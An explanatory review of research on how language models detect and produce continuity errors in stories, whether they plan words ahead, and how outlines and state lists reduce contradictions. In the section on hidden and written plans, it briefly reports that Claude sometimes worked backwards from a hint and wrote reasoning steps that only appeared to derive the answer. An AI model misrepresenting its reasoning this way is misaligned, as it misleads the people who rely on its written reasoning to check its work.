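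The researchers also replaced the error-free stories with ones in which GPT-4o had added context to resolve a planted error. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both became much less accurate. Joan's mistake about the vegetarian had a similar effect on the probes, and together the two results are stronger evidence than either alone that models struggle to recognize when an explanation resolves a contradiction. This evidence is tentative because nobody checked whether GPT-4o's repairs had worked.

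### Longer stories and longer reasoning

On the long stories, o1 had the best accuracy at 61 per cent, ten points higher than a model would score by never reporting an error. o1 missed 71 per cent of the planted errors. Several models did no better than chance.

Longer stories have many more pairs of sentences that might contradict each other, roughly 18,000 in a story of 2,703 words compared with 1,300 in one of 731. Even within the short set, 13 of 14 models scored significantly worse on the longer stories, though the correlations were weak. The sharp drop in scores on the long set is harder to interpret, because no students read those stories and people might also have done badly on them.

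Giving models more time to compare sentences mostly did not help. At low, medium and high reasoning effort, o1's accuracy on short stories was 71, 70 and 69 per cent. When the smaller o3-mini went from fewer than 1,000 tokens of reasoning to more than 5,000, several times the length of the story, its accuracy rose from 55 to 63 per cent, but its location score fell from 52 to 47. On long stories, high effort led it to report errors nearly everywhere, and its location score dropped from 46 to 7. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the exception, improving from 66 to 73 per cent on short stories with extended thinking.

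Sclar and colleagues observed that reasoning models tended to settle on a wrong guess and keep building on it. That would explain the result for o3-mini, which had more room to reason its way into an error. GPT-5 Thinking, by contrast, succeeded on stories that told effects before causes, but the question there named the two events to compare, while a model looking for a plot hole has to find them among thousands of pairs.

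All these models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores can't be used to judge the strongest systems of late 2026. There are few later results. In *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks*, Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2025) trained Qwen2.5 7B on 70 per cent of the short stories using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers. Its accuracy on about 60 unseen stories rose from 57 to 89 per cent, well above the students' 76 per cent.

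A small model probably did not learn to read more closely than English students from fewer than 300 stories. GPT-4 Turbo had rewritten passages in all the training stories with errors and in none of the sound ones, so the model may have learned to recognise the rewriting. One variant of the method produced an average of about eight tokens per story, hardly enough to name a contradiction, yet was right 85 per cent of the time. Gurung and colleagues scored only the yes-or-no answers. Asking the model to identify the contradictory sentences would show whether it had found them.

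This objection applies less to the original comparison. Sclar and colleagues retested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on consistent stories that GPT-4 Turbo had also rewritten from beginning to end, and the scores hardly changed.

Planted errors may be easier to spot than accidental ones. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), every automatic reviewer tested on scientific papers did worse on real mistakes than on contradictions that a model had inserted. At least one newer model also still raises false alarms. In a single run of NC Bench (2026), a test for continuity editors, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus scored 37.5 per cent on an error-free text of about 520 words.

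### The dragon that chased a prince in its sleep

Researchers can also use reading tests to check what models write. Sclar and colleagues asked several models to summarise 200 fairy tales in about 1,000 words each, and to retell the 207 original short stories in a modern setting. They then looked for continuity errors using their best detector, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a second check. In that check, the same model reviewed each error it had reported and tried again if it rejected the error.

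In one of the fairy tales, a dragon is in the middle of a year-long sleep when his brothers wake him, and he chases the prince. Claude 3.5 Haiku's summary left out the waking, so the dragon is asleep and then he is chasing the prince. Every statement in that part of the summary is true of the original, but the summary contradicts itself because it omits the event that made the chase possible. The waking is a necessary cause by the counterfactual test, so a summariser that kept track of causes would have kept it over almost anything else.

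In the modern retellings, the problem was more often that the model kept too much of the old story. A horse that talks to its owner is ordinary in a fairy tale. When a model moved the horse to the present day and nobody in the story was surprised to hear it speak, the event no longer made sense, because the new setting lacked the conventions that had made a talking horse unremarkable.

The detector reported errors in 45 per cent of GPT-4o's summaries, the lowest rate of any model tested. For retellings, the rate ranged from 27 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 53 per cent for GPT-4o mini. These rates are much too high to take at face value, because the detector also flagged 31 per cent of the original fairy tales and 14 per cent of the original short stories, and many of those reports were probably false alarms. Only the difference between the rates for a model's versions and for the originals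 is informative. It was 14 percentage points for GPT-4o's summaries and between 13 and 39 for the retellings.

Even the differences need some adjustment. The detector raises more false alarms on long stories than on short ones, and the summaries were shorter than the original tales, so the true gap for summaries may be larger than 14 points. For the retellings, the true gap could be smaller, because models sometimes wrongly flag magic as a plot hole even in a fairy tale, and they may do so more often when the magic happens in a modern city. People would have to read the retellings to find out how many of the extra errors are real.

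## Whether models plan ahead: rhymes and the choice between "a" and "an"

A writer who knows what will happen later in a story can prepare a reason for it. For example, if Ruth's brother is going to walk to work instead of cycling, the writer can have Ruth lock his bicycle in the shed three sentences earlier. A program that produces one token at a time seems unable to do this, since it never drafts the end before the middle.

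A language model outputs one token at a time, but the calculation behind each token can also represent words that might come later, and attention heads can carry the results forward to later tokens. Training sometimes rewards this. In "She ate an apple", a model that already represents "apple" when it predicts the article will give "an" a higher probability, and so have a lower loss, than one that works out the noun only after the article.

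### The rabbit at the end of the line

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the model considered possible rhymes before it began the second line. The team had expected to show that it wrote word by word and looked for a rhyme only at the end.

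In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to imitate the model's internal calculations using 30 million features. A feature is a pattern of activity that is off most of the time and often responds to one recognisable thing, such as a word, a sound or an idea. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly, then trace which features activate which others.

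Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break after "grab it", before the model had written any of the second line. When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The word "like" also disappeared. Tracing showed that the "rabbit" features had promoted other features that typically come before phrases such as "like a", so the planned word had shaped the middle of the line as well as its end.

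The team also injected the features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the line ended with the injected word 70 per cent of the time, though one of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare". After a first line about moonlight, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", where the meadow makes the colour fit. The injected word fitted less well in other lines, such as one that described a bot named Claude "who tried to be helpful and green".

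Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the tool may have missed some of the plans. They also say their tracing gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose successful cases to publish.

Claude Opus 4.6, a newer and larger model, shows similar behaviour. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on Opus using two other models, one that describes internal activity in words and one that turns a description back into activity. The description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then used the edited description to alter Opus's activity. This worked about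 half the time, giving lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". But that line is the same as the original up to "like a", and those words would suit almost any animal. It is therefore weaker evidence that the plan shaped the words before the rhyme.

### Why an accountant needs "an"

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turned the rabbit result into a general test. By their definition, a model engages in latent planning only if it has an internal representation of a later word that meets two conditions:

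1. Forward planning: the representation causes the model to produce that word, more than one token later.
2. Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to write earlier words that make the later one fit.

A probe can sometimes read a future word from a model's activity even when the model isn't planning. A model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 is easy to predict many steps ahead, but the task requires no planning. In backward planning, a model uses a later word to choose the words before it, and it can represent the later word without doing this. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent Austin as soon as it reaches "Texas", but it would write "is" next whatever the capital was.

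Their simplest test uses sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The expected answer is "accountant", so the next word should be "an", although "a" is much more common in English. They tried five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, and all five wrote "a" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that called for it. The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights wrote "a" every time, even before "accountant". The 4-billion and 8-billion models did better on "an", but only the 14-billion model got more than 80 per cent of these cases right.

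To see whether a representation of "accountant" was responsible, the researchers looked for features active at the word "is". They counted a feature as a planning feature if it made the expected noun more likely, or if the noun appeared in five of the ten texts that activated the feature most. They set the planning features to zero where a model had chosen the right article, and multiplied them by five where it had chosen the wrong one.

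Switching the planning features off made a correct "an" less likely, and boosting them made it much more likely. Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a", which suggests that the models use "a" by default, without planning. Boosting also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion weights. These models had far fewer planning features active when they failed than when they succeeded, so they seem to have the mechanism but use it unreliably.

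One objection is that the "accountant" features might raise the probability of "an" directly, because the two words are associated. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen boosted the planning features while holding all the others fixed. The effect was much weaker than when the other features could change, so most of the usual effect passes through intermediate features that deal with the choice of article.

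Another objection is that a model may store "an accountant" as if it were a single long word. This explanation is less plausible for a second task, in which the number of dogs falls from five to one and the model must continue "Now there" with "is" rather than "are". Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could do the subtraction but still produced "there are 1 dog". Experiments with the Spanish articles "el" and "la" were less successful.

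Smaller models can also choose the article by looking ahead, at least some of the time. In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee (2026) studied three models with 1 to 3 billion weights. Using only the activity just before the article, they included the word after it in their top five guesses about 90 per cent of the time. They then changed the part of this forecast that represents whether the word begins with a vowel sound. At the most effective layers, this switched the article in roughly 84 to 90 per cent of cases.

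Kim and Lee used only passages in which the model predicted both the article and the next word correctly. Their figures therefore show how small models choose the article when they succeed, but don't measure how often that happens, so they conflict less with the Qwen3 results than they seem to.

The researchers also tested whether the models had merely memorised pairs such as "an apple". They made artificial words that differed only in the vowel-sound part of their representation, put them into Chinese sentences and had the models translate. The choice between "a" and "an" followed the change, which is good evidence of a general rule, since no model could have seen these words with an article. But when the researchers asked directly whether such a word began with a vowel sound, the same change had a weak and inconsistent effect on the answers, so the models could use the distinction in writing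 without being able to report it.

### Finding a rhyme without preparing for it

An article is only one word away from its noun, or a few if adjectives come between them. To test planning over a longer distance, Hanna and Ameisen had the five Qwen3 models complete 985 couplets on 43 topics. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed perfectly about 60 per cent of the time, or about 80 per cent if matching vowels also counted, as in "craze" and "page".

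The larger models often had the rhyme sound available from the end of the first line but showed little sign of planning when they began the second. Near the end of the second line, features that signal an approaching line ending became active, and attention heads then retrieved the sound from the first line. One first line ended "where calm once stayed", and the model's reply ended "where the shadows laid". Standard English would use "lay" here, and one might expect such an error if the model fitted the rhyme in late.

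The researchers then suppressed the rhyme sound at the end of the first line and boosted a different one. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40 per cent of couplets, which shows forward planning. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from both the original second line and the altered one, then had the model finish each while still steering it towards the new rhyme. If the model had chosen the earlier words of the altered line to lead up to that rhyme, it should have reached the rhyme more often from that line, but it did so about equally often from either.

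In a few couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model showed signs of planning a short phrase ahead. For example, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers boosted such features while the models continued simple children's stories, the larger models sometimes wrote whole phrases that fit the boosted feature, such as "had a recurring dream".

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that backward planning is hard to learn because each task needs its own mechanism, so a model first exhausts simpler ways to lower its loss. The training method may also make planning less necessary, because a model that fails to predict "an" is still given the correct article from the original text before it has to predict "accountant". Reinforcement learning on a model's own output, where a wrong "a" would stay in the text, might therefore encourage more planning, but they did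 not test this.

### Why studies of the same rhymes disagree

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) call implicit planning "a universal mechanism". They tested 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights, using a method simple enough to repeat on many more. They averaged a model's activity at the end of first lines that shared one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and added the difference between the two averages to the activity for a new line. Without this change, Gemma 2 9B followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

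To check for backward planning, the researchers deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model guess the missing word. Every model chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance. In a separate question-answering test, steering a model towards a different answer changed the article ("a" or "an") before it.

Association may account for some of the rhyme result. A line about a bird's wing is likely to be followed by another about birds, and "sing" is a natural ending for that second line whether or not it has to rhyme. Steering doesn't entirely rule out this explanation, because many "-ight" words, such as "night", "light" and "bright", share a theme. The added activity could make "golden" more likely because the word fits that theme, without any plan to end on "light".

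In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) asked where in the text a model keeps information about the rhyme. They ran each model on two lines that differed only in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied its activity at one token from one run into the other. Copying at the last word often changed the rhyme. Copying at the line break, where Claude 3.5 Haiku had its "rabbit" features, changed the rhyme 67 per cent of the time in Gemma 3 27B. In the other 13 models, the largest of which had 70 billion weights, it changed the rhyme at most 7 per cent of the time.

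Probes could detect the rhyme at the line break in the largest models of all three families tested, but only Gemma 3 27B relied on it there. The others seem to get the rhyme from the last word of the first line whenever they use it. In such a model, the steering used by Maar and colleagues may work much like replacing that word, without altering a plan. Getting the rhyme this way doesn't rule out planning, since a model could still choose the middle words of the second line to suit the rhyme. Ma and Rui measured only the final rhyme, and used only five pairs of lines for the copying test.

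*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter test. To count as planning, a model must have a feature that promotes one particular later word. Suppressing that feature must change the next word and at least one word in between, and must also remove the later word. Gemma 2 2B completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but none of its features passed this test. The features for "habit" mattered only just before the word itself, so the model had improvised.

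The same small model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list by the second item in each entry, which requires a "1" later in the line because Python counts from zero. A feature for that "1" was already active when the model wrote the comma before the sorting instruction. When researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed.

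For couplets, the five studies compare as follows:

| Study | Models | What counts as planning | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Features for a later word change both that word and the line leading up to it | Plans in at least some poems |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | One feature promotes a particular word and changes the words before it | Improvises |
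| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models | The line leads to the right rhyme sound more often than chance | All plan, larger ones more |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Five sizes of Qwen3 | A line steered to a new rhyme leads to it better than the old line does | Rhyme found early, little preparation |
| Ma and Rui | 14 open models | Activity at a given token controls the later rhyme | Only Gemma 3 27B uses the line break |

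Much of the disagreement is about how specific a plan has to be. A model that plans to end the line with any word that rhymes with "grab it" can pass Maar and colleagues' test but fail Nainani and colleagues' test, which requires it to plan for "habit" specifically. The results are consistent if most of these models use the rhyme sound while writing the second line, but few select the final word before they start the line.

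### Paragraphs and scenes

Planning to end a line with "rabbit" requires looking much less far ahead than planning for a queen to die of grief in chapter twelve. Evidence that models plan on a larger scale is much weaker, and most of it comes from reading a model's activity rather than changing it.

Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *ParaScopes*, tried to reconstruct the next paragraph from the activity of Llama 3.2 3B at a paragraph break. Their reconstructions were about as close to the real paragraph as text written by a model that had seen only the real one's first five tokens. At the start of a text, they could often recover the general subject but seldom the details of the outline. In a larger model, Gemma 2 9B, information about the next paragraph's topic was almost absent until the paragraph break.

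The closest study to plot planning is *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers asked four open models with 24 to 32 billion weights to "Write a long story" and collected 2,000 stories. Another model picked out 23,355 main events and labelled each as one or more of three types of change: within a character, between characters or in the outside world. The researchers then trained probes to predict a later event's labels from the writing model's activity at the end of an earlier event.

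The probes beat a guess based on how common each label was, up to at least four events ahead. For one of the models, OLMo 3.1 32B, the probes scored 0.701 on the next event and the guess scored 0.472, where 1 is perfect. But the story so far also helps predict what happens next, since a quarrel makes a reconciliation more likely whether or not the writer has one in mind. The better of the two main predictors that used only the text scored 0.611 on OLMo's next event. Another, which used only the most recent text, scored higher than that but still lower than the probes. Beyond the next event, the probes did not reliably beat both main text predictors in any model.

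Jung and colleagues also altered OLMo's activity the whole time it was writing new stories. Depending on the direction, the share of events that changed a relationship rose by 17 percentage points or fell by 24. The same approach failed on Gemma 4 31B, whose text often broke down when the alterations were stronger. The OLMo result shows only that the researchers could make a story more or less social overall, not that the model had chosen a later event and was preparing for it. They say their results do not establish a planning process. The labels are also broad. For example, "a change between characters" covers both a wedding and a betrayal.

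### Hidden plans and written ones

Maar and colleagues call planning implicit when the plan exists only in a model's internal activity, and explicit when the model writes it out. Outlines are explicit plans, and so are the steps a reasoning model writes before its answer. The rhyme experiments looked for implicit plans, and Jung and colleagues turned off reasoning mode in the two models that had it. A weak result in these tests therefore doesn't mean a model would plan badly if it could write notes first.

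In most tasks, models seem to work out much of their written reasoning as they write, rather than copy it from a complete hidden plan. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tested how well a model's activity during its written reasoning predicts the next eight tokens. Accuracy generally fell for tokens further ahead, and longer foresight appeared only in tasks whose steps follow a regular pattern.

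The steps a model writes out can also mislead. Anthropic reports that when it gave Claude a hard math problem with a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards from the hint, writing intermediate steps that would lead to it. The steps then appeared to produce an answer that Claude already had.

An outline for a story helps more directly, by putting later events in the text the model reads before each new token. If the outline includes "the brother walks to work," attention heads can look that up like any other sentence. A model could then lock the shed in the first scene because the outline mentions the walk, even if it could not plan that far ahead internally.

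## Contradictions in generated stories of up to 10,000 words

An outline can specify that a character will walk to work, but it probably won't give his age or the colour of his shed. The model invents such details as it writes and may contradict them later. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how often that happens. Its test, ConStory-Bench, came out in March 2026 and asks models for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words.

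### Two thousand stories to order

The researchers took stories from seven public collections and had o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, turn them into 2,000 requests of four types:

- **Generation (751 requests):** the model gets only a bare idea, such as a dog that has lived on table scraps and must now keep to a strict diet.
- **Continuation (432):** it gets the start of a story and has to carry on from there.
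- **Expansion (422):** it gets a short but fairly complete plot. In one, the manager of a pizza shop in Alaska makes a delivery himself and meets a moose.
- **Completion (395):** it gets a beginning and an ending. One story has to open at a spring party and end with the hero in a moonlit college quad, having decided whether to tell his new girlfriend about his ex.

A program called ConStory-Checker, which also runs on o4-mini, then looks for 19 subtypes of error in five categories:

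| Category | Subtypes |
|---|---|
| Timeline and plot | Dates, durations, being in two places at once, causeless effects, broken causal logic, abandoned plot elements |
| Characters | Memory, knowledge, fluctuating skills, forgotten abilities |
| World | Basic rules, social norms, geography |
| Factual detail | Appearance, names, quantities |
| Narrative style | Point of view, tone, style |

Most contradictions in these stories are continuity errors. A dropped subplot or a change of tone is also a fault, but it may not contradict anything.

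The checker works in four stages:

1. It goes through the story once for each category and picks out passages that might conflict.
2. It compares these passages in pairs and labels each pair consistent or contradictory.
3. For each contradiction, it quotes both passages, records where they are and explains the conflict.
4. It puts the results into a standard report, so that a person can look up the quotations.

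In one story, the checker found that Dorian has blue eyes in the sixth paragraph but emerald eyes like his twin's in the seventeenth.

### Errors per 10,000 words

A longer story gives a model more chances to go wrong, so the researchers divide the number of errors by the length:

consistency error density = errors / (words / 10,000).

A story of 8,000 words with two errors has a density of 2 / 0.8, or 2.5 errors per 10,000 words. A model's score is the average density of its stories, so errors in short stories carry a lot of weight. One error in a story of 800 words gives a density of 12.5, which adds as much to the average as ten errors spread evenly over five stories of 8,000 words.

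These are some of the results for the 21 systems in the main comparison:

| System | Error density | Average words | Errors per story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 0.113 | 9,050 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.305 | 5,584 | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 8,929 | 0.37 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.528 | 4,949 | 0.18 |
| LongWriter-Zero | 0.669 | 13,393 | 0.53 |
| SuperWriter | 0.674 | 6,036 | 0.38 |
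| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 1,241 | 0.09 |
| DOME | 1.033 | 8,399 | 0.84 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 3.447 | 1,442 | 0.38 |
| LongAlign-13B | 3.664 | 1,624 | 0.20 |

GPT-5 made 0.09 detected errors per story, or about one in every eleven stories. GPT-4o made just as few per story, but its stories were about a seventh as long. To allow for this, the researchers also ranked the systems on each request by the number of words divided by one more than the number of errors. GPT-5 still came first by that measure, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved up to second because it wrote much more than Gemini. However, a single error halves a story's score, so a 9,000-word story with one wrong date scores the same as a flawless story of 4,500 words.

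None of the 21 systems that Li, Guo and colleagues tested averaged one detected error per story. For 18 of them the average was 0.41 or less, so well over half of their stories had no detected error. These counts make the paper's conclusion that most models still struggle with consistency and make a considerable number of errors look overstated. The models had more obvious trouble with length, since only four averaged the 8,000 words requested.

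### How far to trust the checker

To test the checker, the researchers had another model write 200 stories containing 1,000 deliberate errors, and the checker found only 55 per cent of the errors. If it finds the same share in ordinary stories, the true error rates are nearly double the reported ones, and GPT-5 makes about one error in every six stories.

Two professional writers of web novels did much worse on the same stories, finding on average 14 per cent of the errors according to the paper's table, or 17 per cent according to its text. But they earned a dollar a story and finished all 200 within two days, so they are unlikely to have read carefully. The English students who looked for continuity errors in old tales caught 64 per cent, though those tales were much shorter.

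Some of the errors that the checker reports are probably not errors. In the test, 88 per cent of its reports matched a planted error. The other 72 reports come to 0.36 per story, which is four times the total number of errors per story that it reported for GPT-5. Either the checker raises fewer false alarms on stories with fewer errors, or some of the 72 were real mistakes that nobody had planted. In both cases, its accuracy on stories with many errors is a poor guide to its accuracy on GPT-5's stories.

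The paper prints five of the checker's reports as examples of its work, and at least two of them are doubtful. In one, a narrator has been hitching rides since the age of 21, "a full decade before the millennium turned", and later says it has been about six years. The checker treated this as ten years against six, but both statements are true if the story takes place in 1996. In the other, a narrator who lives beneath a ruined opera house recalls a night when it was "alive with anticipation", but that night could have been before the building fell into ruin.

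A different judge finds far more contradictions. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026) tests two newer models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on 100 of the generation requests, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge. When the models wrote 10,000 words in one go, the judge reported 8.0 contradictions per 10,000 words for Luna and 9.3 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Luna is unlikely to contradict itself 70 times as often as GPT-5, so most of the gap must come from the measurement.

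Part of the difference comes from how errors are counted. According to Wan and Chen, ConStory-Bench's published code counts how many of the 19 subtypes occur in a story, so three wrong dates count once. Counted this way, their figures fall to 5.4 and 6.2. The wording of the judge's instructions also affects the count. When Wan and Chen explicitly told the same judge that every chapter was in scope, it reported nearly three times as many problems in the same 20 stories, and people who checked these reports confirmed about the same proportion as before.

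The choice of judge probably explains much of the rest. *ConWriter* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by a different team about a story-writing system, used the original o4-mini checker on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. At 12,000 words the model scored 0.66 overall and 1.32 on the five generation requests, compared with 6.2 from the other judge.

The higher figures are inflated. Wan and Chen inserted 120 pairs of contradictory statements into stories, and their judge detected all of them but counted each one under about four subtypes on average. It also reported a contradiction of the expected type in a quarter of the control pairs, which did not conflict. If it treats ordinary mistakes the same way, its 5.4 subtypes for Luna may represent only one or two separate errors per 10,000 words. That would still be enough to justify the view that models struggle, and it is better evidence than the original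 counts. Scores from one judge can rank models, but they don't measure how many errors a careful reader would find.

### Wrong details and missing causes

The most common errors were in factual detail and in timeline and plot. GPT-5 made 0.061 factual errors and 0.024 timeline and plot errors per 10,000 words, and no more than 0.005 in any other category. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 0.224 and 0.128. Most models did worst when given only a bare idea. Claude made 0.67 errors per 10,000 words when generating a story from an idea and 0.39 when continuing an existing one. GPT-5 was an exception and did worst on completions.

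Some kinds of error also tended to appear in the same stories. The correlation was 0.30 between factual errors and errors about characters, and close to zero between errors of style and all other kinds. Li, Guo and colleagues suggest that the related kinds share a cause. They may, but longer stories have more room for every kind of error, which alone would produce some correlation.

Three of the subtypes come close to events without a reason. A causeless effect is an important development that nothing has prepared, such as a skill that a character never learned. Broken causal logic covers effects that are out of proportion to their causes or break the story's own rules. An abandoned plot element is a mystery, a quarrel or a goal that the story sets up and then drops. Li, Guo and colleagues report the timeline and plot category only as a whole, but Wan and Chen give each subtype separately.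 For stories of 10,000 words written in one go, their judge reported these numbers per 10,000 words:

| Subtype | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Causeless effect | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Broken causal logic | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Abandoned plot element | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| All 19 subtypes | 9.29 | 7.96 |

Together the three make up about a fifth of all reports for each model. Wrong quantities alone, such as ages that don't add up, account for 1.56 and 1.55. The checker depends on finding pairs of passages, so a judge can quote two ages that disagree but has nothing to quote when a reason is missing. These figures therefore don't show that models are better at motives than at arithmetic.

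### Length and position

The number of errors rose roughly in proportion to story length. The correlation was 0.97 for DeepSeek-V3.2 but only 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so length explains much less for some models. One might expect errors to grow faster than this, because the number of sentence pairs that could conflict roughly quadruples when a story doubles in length.

One possible explanation is that judges overlook more in longer texts. Wan and Chen saw this when they gave their judge complete stories by an early version of their system. The judge reported 3.7 contradictions at 20,000 words and 9.3 at 100,000, only about two and a half times as many for five times the length. They continued to give the judge the whole story but then had it report only contradictions that surfaced in roughly the last 10,000 words.

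With this correction, the number of contradictions grew close to proportionally with story length. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, working from a running summary, produced 9.2 contradictions per 10,000 words in stories of 10,000 words and 11.8 per 10,000 in stories of 100,000. The density rose by less than a third, even though a sentence near the end of the longer stories has, on average, about 19 times as much earlier text to conflict with as a sentence in the shorter ones. Most details probably never come up again, so later text can't contradict them.

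Short tests can still overstate how consistent a model is. *When Stories Evolve* (2026) studied stories that models developed in 20 steps and looked at when each story first contradicted itself. Among the frontier models, 56.1 per cent of these first contradictions came after the tenth step. If the risk were the same at every step, slightly less than half would, so for these models the risk seems to grow as the story goes on. For the Qwen models, the share was 36.9 per cent.

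Li, Guo and colleagues recorded where in a story each fact first appears and where the text contradicts it. For six of the seven subtypes they looked at, the fact appeared on average 20 to 24 per cent of the way through and the contradiction 34 to 49 per cent. Conflicts about geography had the widest average gap, 31 per cent of the story, or about 3,100 words in a 10,000-word story. Confusions of point of view had a gap of only 4.7 per cent, so they arise within a page or so.

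The researchers say the contradictions cluster in the middle of the story, between 40 and 60 per cent of the way through, but most of the averages in their table are earlier. An average can't show clustering anyway, since evenly spread errors would also average 50 per cent. A more useful comparison is with two points chosen at random, which would fall on average a third and two thirds of the way through. The two conflicting statements in the reported contradictions come earlier than that on average. Perhaps stories establish most of their facts near the start and soon use them again, or perhaps the checker examines the first half more thoroughly.

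### Uncertainty as a warning sign

A model's own probabilities might reveal that it is about to make a mistake. Li, Guo and colleagues tested this with entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where the sum runs over the likeliest tokens and p is the probability of each. If two tokens have a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy is 1 bit. If one has 0.9 and the other 0.1, it is 0.47.

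For a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights, average entropy was 12 per cent higher in passages with errors than in the whole text (1.28 bits against 1.14). For a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights, the difference was 19 per cent (1.28 against 1.07). The researchers infer that a model "does not err unknowingly", and propose that a writing program stop and check the story whenever entropy passes a threshold.

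The evidence doesn't show that a model's uncertainty can reliably warn of errors. Passages with errors are full of names, dates and ages, which are hard to predict even when they are right. A fair test would compare wrong dates with correct dates, but this one compares them with everything, including easy words such as "the". The researchers also didn't measure how often there would be false alarms. And models make some mistakes with high confidence, as when GPT-3 called Sally "she".

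### Outlines and running summaries

Most attempts to prevent contradictions divide the writing into steps. In the simplest, the model writes an outline, then writes the story one chapter at a time with the outline in the prompt. A fixed outline won't include details the model invents in later steps, such as a scar or a birthday in chapter three, so the program also needs some record of what the model has written.

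ConStory-Bench includes two multi-step systems, DOME and SuperWriter. DOME adjusts its outline as it writes and stores facts as links between people, places and things. SuperWriter has a model plan, draft and revise. Both had higher error densities than GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 writing without such steps. They run on different underlying models, though, so the comparison can't show whether the extra steps helped or hurt.

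Wan and Chen made a fairer comparison by having the same models write with and without DOME. With DOME, contradictions rose from 9.3 to 16.8 per 10,000 words for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 8.0 to 11.4 for GPT-5.6 Luna, although they could afford only 20 DOME stories per model. Li, Yang and colleagues found that DOME did worse than plain writing at 3,000 words, better at 6,000 and about the same at 12,000. The two teams can't have run the same version of DOME, because it called the model about 3,500 times per story in one study and between 16 and 32 times in the other.

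To save computation, a model can work from a running summary. After each chapter, it rewrites its summary of the story so far, then writes the next chapter from the summary and the outline. Facts can change each time the summary is rewritten. In one of Wan and Chen's stories, a magic stone sings in chapters 2 and 3 when it meets the heroes. Later summaries describe it as humming and pulsing, and by chapter 8 the model writes in the summary that the stone "has never sung". It then has the stone sing as if for the first time. In another story, a man's birthday changes from 14 March to 17 October in the same way. That story's summary was over 4,000 words long, so lack of space wasn't the problem.

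### Keeping a list instead

Wan and Chen's system, NSTAgent, keeps separate entries instead of a summary. One set describes each character's present location, goal, relationships, knowledge, possessions and condition. Another lists past events that may matter later. A third lists what the story has set up but not yet delivered, such as the answer to a mystery. After each chapter, the model updates only the entries that need changing, and it can look up earlier chapters when the entries aren't enough.

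The table gives contradictions per 10,000 words for stories written with a running summary and with NSTAgent:

| Model and method | 10,000 words | 20,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, summary | 9.2 | 10.9 | 11.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, NSTAgent | 6.4 | 8.4 | 8.9 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, NSTAgent | 6.8 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.2 |

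At 10,000 words, Luna did as well with a summary as with the list. At novel length, the list helped both models. A 100,000-word story by DeepSeek cost about $1.32 to produce. The judge comes from the same family as DeepSeek-V4-Flash and might favour its writing, but that wouldn't explain a difference between two methods that use the same model.

The list of what the story still owed the reader helped less than one would hope. When Luna wrote stories of 100,000 words, it abandoned plot elements about as often with NSTAgent as with a summary (1.90 against 1.94 per 10,000 words). The finished stories still had between eight and nine open items on average, so a model can leave a question unanswered even when the program keeps reminding it until the last page.

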